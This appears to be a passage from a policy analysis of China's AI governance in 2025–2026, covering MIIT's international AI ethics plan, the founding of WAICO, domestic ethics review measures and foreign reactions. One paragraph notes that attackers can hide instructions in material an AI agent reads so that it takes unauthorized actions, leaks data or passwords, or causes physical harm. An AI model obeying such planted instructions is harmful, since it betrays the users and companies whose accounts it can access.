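Liu praised the Action Plan for putting development at the center of AI governance, and considered tiered management better than uniform rules. The plan, however, lists development as one of six principles and does not rank them. Outside China, Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance* (2025) highlighted the plan's support for UN processes. Concordia AI, a non-state organization that hosted a forum at the conference, saw strong support in the plan for international safety measures such as joint testing. But it doubted its practical effect because the plan came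 from WAIC rather than directly from the central government, and no agency had publicly taken charge of carrying it out.

Yao's review, published for WAIC 2026, gives a much more favorable account of the following year. It comes from a Fudan center that was launched at the 2025 opening ceremony, so it is not independent. Its examples are still useful for checking individual points.

The UN measures in point 11 went ahead. The General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, and the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026 to discuss the panel's preliminary findings. China had supported both, but UN members were already negotiating their terms when the Action Plan appeared, so neither can be credited to the plan.

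There was also some progress on capacity building. In October 2025, 38 people from 21 countries attended a training workshop in Shanghai. China's weather service presented an early-warning system at the 2025 opening and had deployed it in seven countries by April 2026.

Other items in the review are harder to attribute to the plan. Yao counts more than a billion downloads of Alibaba's open Qwen models, which are a company's products. He also includes a UN resolution and an AI model for power grids, both from 2024. His chapter on China's own work gives no example of countries recognizing each other's safety tests. The closest is an agreement between China and Southeast Asian countries to promote a joint AI safety network. Yao writes that some projects still have to prove their effectiveness.

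One result can be traced to CAICT, MIIT's research institute, which led work on international standards that the ITU has since released. The standards cover platforms for large models, code generation, and systems that look up documents before answering. Point 8 encourages this kind of work, though Yao doesn't say when it began.

MIIT and seven other bodies drew up *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) in December 2025 and published them in January. That month, Vice Minister Zhang Yunming put the country's AI computing capacity at 1,590 exaflops, or 1,590 quintillion operations per second (China Daily, 2026). Both fit the Action Plan's points on industry and infrastructure. But the ministry's manufacturing program is more likely to be based on the State Council's "AI Plus" policy, issued in August 2025, than on an international conference document.

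## 2026: MIIT's ethics plan and the founding of a world AI organization

MIIT made its most prominent diplomatic appearance on AI in Geneva on 6 July, eleven days before WAIC 2026. Li Lecheng, then the minister, led China's delegation at the opening of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting of governments, companies and researchers. Securities Times (2026), a Chinese financial newspaper, reported that he backed the UN as the main channel for governing AI. He also offered to help other countries, especially in the global South, develop AI technology and services, and called for a governance framework and standards with broad support.

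The Shanghai Declaration and the 2025 Action Plan contain much the same positions. The president, the premier, diplomats and Shanghai's leaders had presented China's earlier statements on governing AI, but in Geneva the minister for industry spoke for the country.

### WAICO and Xi's speech

Just before the conference opened on 17 July, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Ng and Chan (2026) name Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan among the signatories in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, a report for the Associated Press. They write that the 29 signed "with China", which would make 30 members, while Thome counts 29 founding members. State media describe WAICO as an intergovernmental organization that will promote global AI governance from its headquarters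 in Shanghai, and Thome wrote in August that little else was known about it. Neither Thome nor the Associated Press report connects MIIT with its founding.

Xi Jinping attended WAIC for the first time and gave the keynote speech. The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand also attended, as did UN secretary-general António Guterres. Xi said that no single country should dominate AI, and he objected to "overstretching the concept of national security", a longstanding Chinese complaint about American technology controls.

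Xi also pledged that China would provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training over the next five years, and give 30 countries access to its AI weather-warning system, which had reached seven countries by April. He promised more cooperation with six regional and political groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The numbers make these pledges easier to check than anything in the declarations of 2024 and 2025.

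### The ethics plan

The International AI Ethics Governance Action Plan also came out on 17 July. The full text followed on 22 July, two days after the conference closed, according to MLex's *China unveils global AI-ethics plan with tiered-risk framework* (2026). The drafters placed the plan within the framework of the Pact for the Future, a UN agreement of 2024, and its annex on digital technology, the Global Digital Compact. They ask countries to act in five areas, in ways that suit national conditions, as Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reported:

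1. ethical governance throughout the life cycle of AI;
2. controls that depend on the type and level of risk;
3. "agile" governance;
4. cooperation among the companies in a supply chain;
5. a favorable social environment.

A lifecycle approach means that ethical checks start with the choice of data and the design of a system and continue while people use it. A single check before release would miss problems that appear only in use or come from a later update. Agile governance usually means that regulators revise their rules quickly as the technology changes.

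The second area covers the "categorized and tiered" management that the 2025 Action Plan called on governments and developers to explore. MLex described tiered ethics governance as the plan's main request to governments. It also reported a proposal to treat two newer technologies separately: AI agents and embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a robot or another physical machine. Official summaries do not define the tiers or explain how oversight of agents would differ from oversight of robots.

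There are practical reasons for treating agents separately. Zhao (2026) explains in *China's new AI rules* that an agent can plan a task, use several tools and act with little human involvement. Security researchers have found that attackers can hide instructions in the material an agent reads to make it take unauthorized actions. A chatbot that only produces text can mislead its user, but an agent with access to accounts can also leak a company's data or passwords, and a robot can physically injure people.

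The conference included much discussion of these problems. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, attended forums where speakers asked whether agents should bear legal liability and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from manufacture to end of life. She described the sessions in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of five expert comments from a Stanford University project. Like MIIT, the Cyberspace Administration was working on the subject, with its own new initiative on the global governance of AI agents.

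MIIT says it will encourage companies along the AI supply chain to define their rights and responsibilities, which is its main request of them. Otherwise, if one company trains a model, a second builds a medical product on it and a third sells that product to hospitals, each could blame the others when a patient is harmed. MIIT also wants developers to create and share open-source tools that explain a model's decisions, protect privacy and correct bias.

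MIIT promised to work with international organizations to carry out the plan, mainly by helping developing countries build their capacity for ethical governance. It also promised to promote ethics teaching in the national education system and to protect the rights of women, children, older people and people with disabilities. MIIT doesn't oversee schools, so it would need the education ministry's help with the teaching. Xinhua's reports on these steps mention no budget, deadline or partner organization.

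### What "joint guidance" means

Xinhua reported in English that the plan came out "under the joint guidance of" MIIT and "relevant parties". Its Chinese report from earlier that day used an equivalent phrase, 共同指导发布 ("jointly guided the release"). In Chinese official usage, a guiding body typically backs and directs work that another body carries out, so the phrase does not show who wrote the plan or in whose name it was issued. "Parties" (方面) is also a looser word than "departments" (部门) and could include research institutes or industry associations, although MLex described MIIT's partners as government bodies.

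Xinhua's Korean service used stronger wording the next morning, reporting that MIIT had released the plan with other ministries. But the Korean article is a translation, so the Chinese wording should carry more weight.

On the evening of 17 July, the central government's English website posted Xinhua's reports on two action plans from the conference, three minutes apart. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) reports that the NDRC and other departments "jointly issued" their plan. Xinhua did not use the same verb for MIIT and the ethics plan, and the difference was probably deliberate.

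Joint guidance is still stronger evidence of MIIT's involvement than there is for the Shanghai Declaration or the 2025 Action Plan. MIIT is the only ministry Xinhua names in connection with the ethics plan, and it has publicly taken on implementing the plan.

### The ethics rules at home

MIIT's authorship is much clearer in China's domestic rules on AI ethics. On 7 August 2025, twelve days after the release of the 2025 Action Plan, MIIT published draft measures on its website for public comment, listing itself first among eleven issuing bodies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated them as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026).

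The draft applies to AI research and development in China that could endanger human health, dignity, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Companies, universities, hospitals and research institutes are responsible for reviewing their own projects. Those with the means must set up an ethics committee that includes experts in AI, its applications, ethics and law, and must let it work independently. Others can hire an outside service center.

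Before a review, the project head submits an application describing the algorithms, data sources, testing methods and expected users. It must also cover the risks from intended use, misuse and abuse, and include a plan for controlling them. Reviewers then check, among other things, whether the system could discriminate, whether users can intervene in its operation, and whether investigators could use logs to trace a fault to the person responsible. The committee can approve the project, ask for changes or reject it.

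The amount of scrutiny depends on the risk and the urgency:

| Procedure | When it applies | Who reviews | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Ordinary cases | At least five committee members | Decision within 30 days, follow-up normally within 12 months |
| Simplified | Risks no greater than in daily life, or minor changes to an approved project | At least two members | Committee sets the follow-up interval |
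| Expert | Projects on a national list | The committee, then a panel set up by the authorities | Panel's opinion within 30 days, follow-up normally within six months |
| Emergency | Sudden public incidents | The committee or service center | Normally 72 hours, or 36 for the first stage of a listed project |

The national list has three entries. One covers systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behavior, emotions or health. Another covers highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health is at risk. This would include some robots and agents, though the draft names neither. The third covers algorithms and applications that can mobilize public opinion or steer "social consciousness". Ethics in these rules includes political control, and according to CSET's summary, one purpose of a review is to protect the Communist Party-led social order. Xinhua's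 summaries of the international plan do not mention public opinion.

A listed project may skip the expert panel if it already needs official registration or approval under the rules for generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media, and meeting ethics requirements is a condition of that approval. Many consumer chatbots could avoid the strictest procedure because another regulator already examines them.

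The draft puts the science ministry in overall charge of research ethics and makes MIIT, with other departments, responsible for AI. MIIT also shares the power to interpret the measures with other departments. Offenders face penalties under the law on scientific progress.

Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026) dates the final version's adoption to 20 March. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, says it was issued on 2 April. MIIT announced it the next day, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The number of issuing bodies fell from eleven to ten, and "ethics management services" in the title became "ethics review and services". The final version kept the three listed categories, the 30-day limit for the expert panel and the six-month follow-up, according to a question-and-answer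 article in China Electronics News. The article also said small companies would get more help with ethics reviews, to reduce their costs.

Zhu (2026), in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, called the measures China's first dedicated regulations of this kind. But general rules from 2023 had already made institutions responsible for reviewing the ethics of their own research, including AI research, as Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) explains.

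In May, MIIT announced a pilot program for AI ethics reviews, starting in provinces and cities with a national pilot zone for AI innovation and application, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Shanghai probably qualifies, because its Pudong district has had such a zone since 2019. The Xinhua report cites algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI as growing risks.

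The international plan and these measures both combine risk-based controls with attention to ethics throughout a project, encourage developers to share ethics tools as open source, and support teaching about ethics. MIIT led the domestic work and guided the international plan less than four months after the final measures appeared, so its officials probably supplied some of the plan's substance. Unlike the plan, which is an appeal to other governments, the measures have legal force, and a Chinese company that ignores them can face penalties.

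### The planning ministry's document

The NDRC's AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan, released at the same conference, is broader. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists its eight initiatives. Four concern what a country needs to develop AI: high-quality data, computing power, open-source software and trained people. The others cover AI use across industries, rules and standards, safety governance, and AI for the common good.

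The plan proposes "trustworthy" data spaces through which organizations in selected industries could exchange data across borders, and platforms for industrial cooperation between countries, according to Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026). China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that the plan also encourages countries to build international open-source communities together. The NDRC published ten case studies of Chinese cooperation abroad alongside the plan, its third such collection in three years.

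Xinhua does not name the "other government departments" that issued the document, but MIIT may well be one of them, since it works on industrial applications, standards and open source. The two plans also overlap on ethics and help for developing countries, and it is unclear how the NDRC and MIIT will divide that work.

### Ke Jixin's speech

Vice Minister Ke Jixin spoke for MIIT at the main forum on the afternoon of 17 July. His subject was mostly industry, and the technology news site TMTPost (2026) reported his figures:

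- a core AI industry worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan, with over 6,200 companies;
- 2,185 exaflops of AI computing power;
- more than 140 makers of humanoid robots, with over 400 products;
- use of AI by more than 30 percent of larger industrial companies.

Ke's figure for computing power is 37 percent above the ministry's January figure. The industry's reported size has more than doubled since 2023, while the number of companies has risen by about 44 percent. As with the ministry's earlier totals, a change in the definition of "core" could explain part of the increase.

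Ke announced a manufacturing innovation center for AI and a program called "model-data resonance" (模数共振) to coordinate work on computing power, algorithms and data. Humanoid robots will train in real workplaces, and MIIT will help AI suppliers find industrial customers. He also promised faster work on urgently needed standards and high-performance open-source models for the rest of the world.

He included the ethics review pilots among these plans. They appear to be the first specific program for dealing with AI's risks mentioned in published accounts of MIIT officials' speeches at WAIC since 2018. TMTPost's summary does not mention the international ethics plan, which came out the same day.

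### Reactions and follow-up

Foreign specialists paid most attention to Xi's speech. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin wrote in DigiChina's collection that it contained his first known reference to losing control of AI specifically. She doubted that he meant what safety researchers abroad mean by it, since Chinese officials also use "control" for political control and cybersecurity. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that Xi gave safety a prominent place, whereas Chinese leaders had tended to leave it to the end of their remarks. In her view, Chinese models are now close enough to the frontier that Beijing needs to address other countries' concerns if it wants to lead, but she left open whether action would follow.

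Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expected stricter testing of Chinese models before release. She described WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and to draw developing countries toward Chinese technology. She wrote that China's earlier attempts to create technology organizations had not been very successful, and that she wanted to see a broader range of members before judging this one. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told the Associated Press that WAICO could be China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains.

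Johanna Costigan, a DigiChina editor, was the most skeptical of its contributors. She thought China's offers would appeal to countries without leading AI companies, but doubted that Beijing would put cultural diversity ahead of its own politics. Taiwan is developing a language model with its own government data and minority languages, and she found it hard to imagine China supporting that.

None of the five contributors discussed MIIT's ethics plan, although the collection covers the documents from the NDRC and the Cyberspace Administration. One reason may be that the full text was published late.

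Chinese commentators present the same events as a service to other countries. Xiao argued just before the conference that AI governance should provide global public goods and not become a tool for containing a rival's technology. Xinhua's Chinese-language report likewise calls the ethics plan an important public good from China. In August, the Global Times press release *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) claimed that China was turning principles into more concrete action. Xi's training places and the domestic review rules partly support that claim. The ethics plan supports it less, because the plan depends on what other governments choose to do.

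At a press conference on 26 August, MIIT Vice Minister Xin Guobin said that many countries had responded positively to the ethics plan, according to Beijing Daily (2026). He did not name the countries or describe what they had done. He also said that several cities were trying out ethics reviews and that China had completed nearly 200 key AI standards. The post of minister, which Li Lecheng held when he was in Geneva, fell vacant in November.
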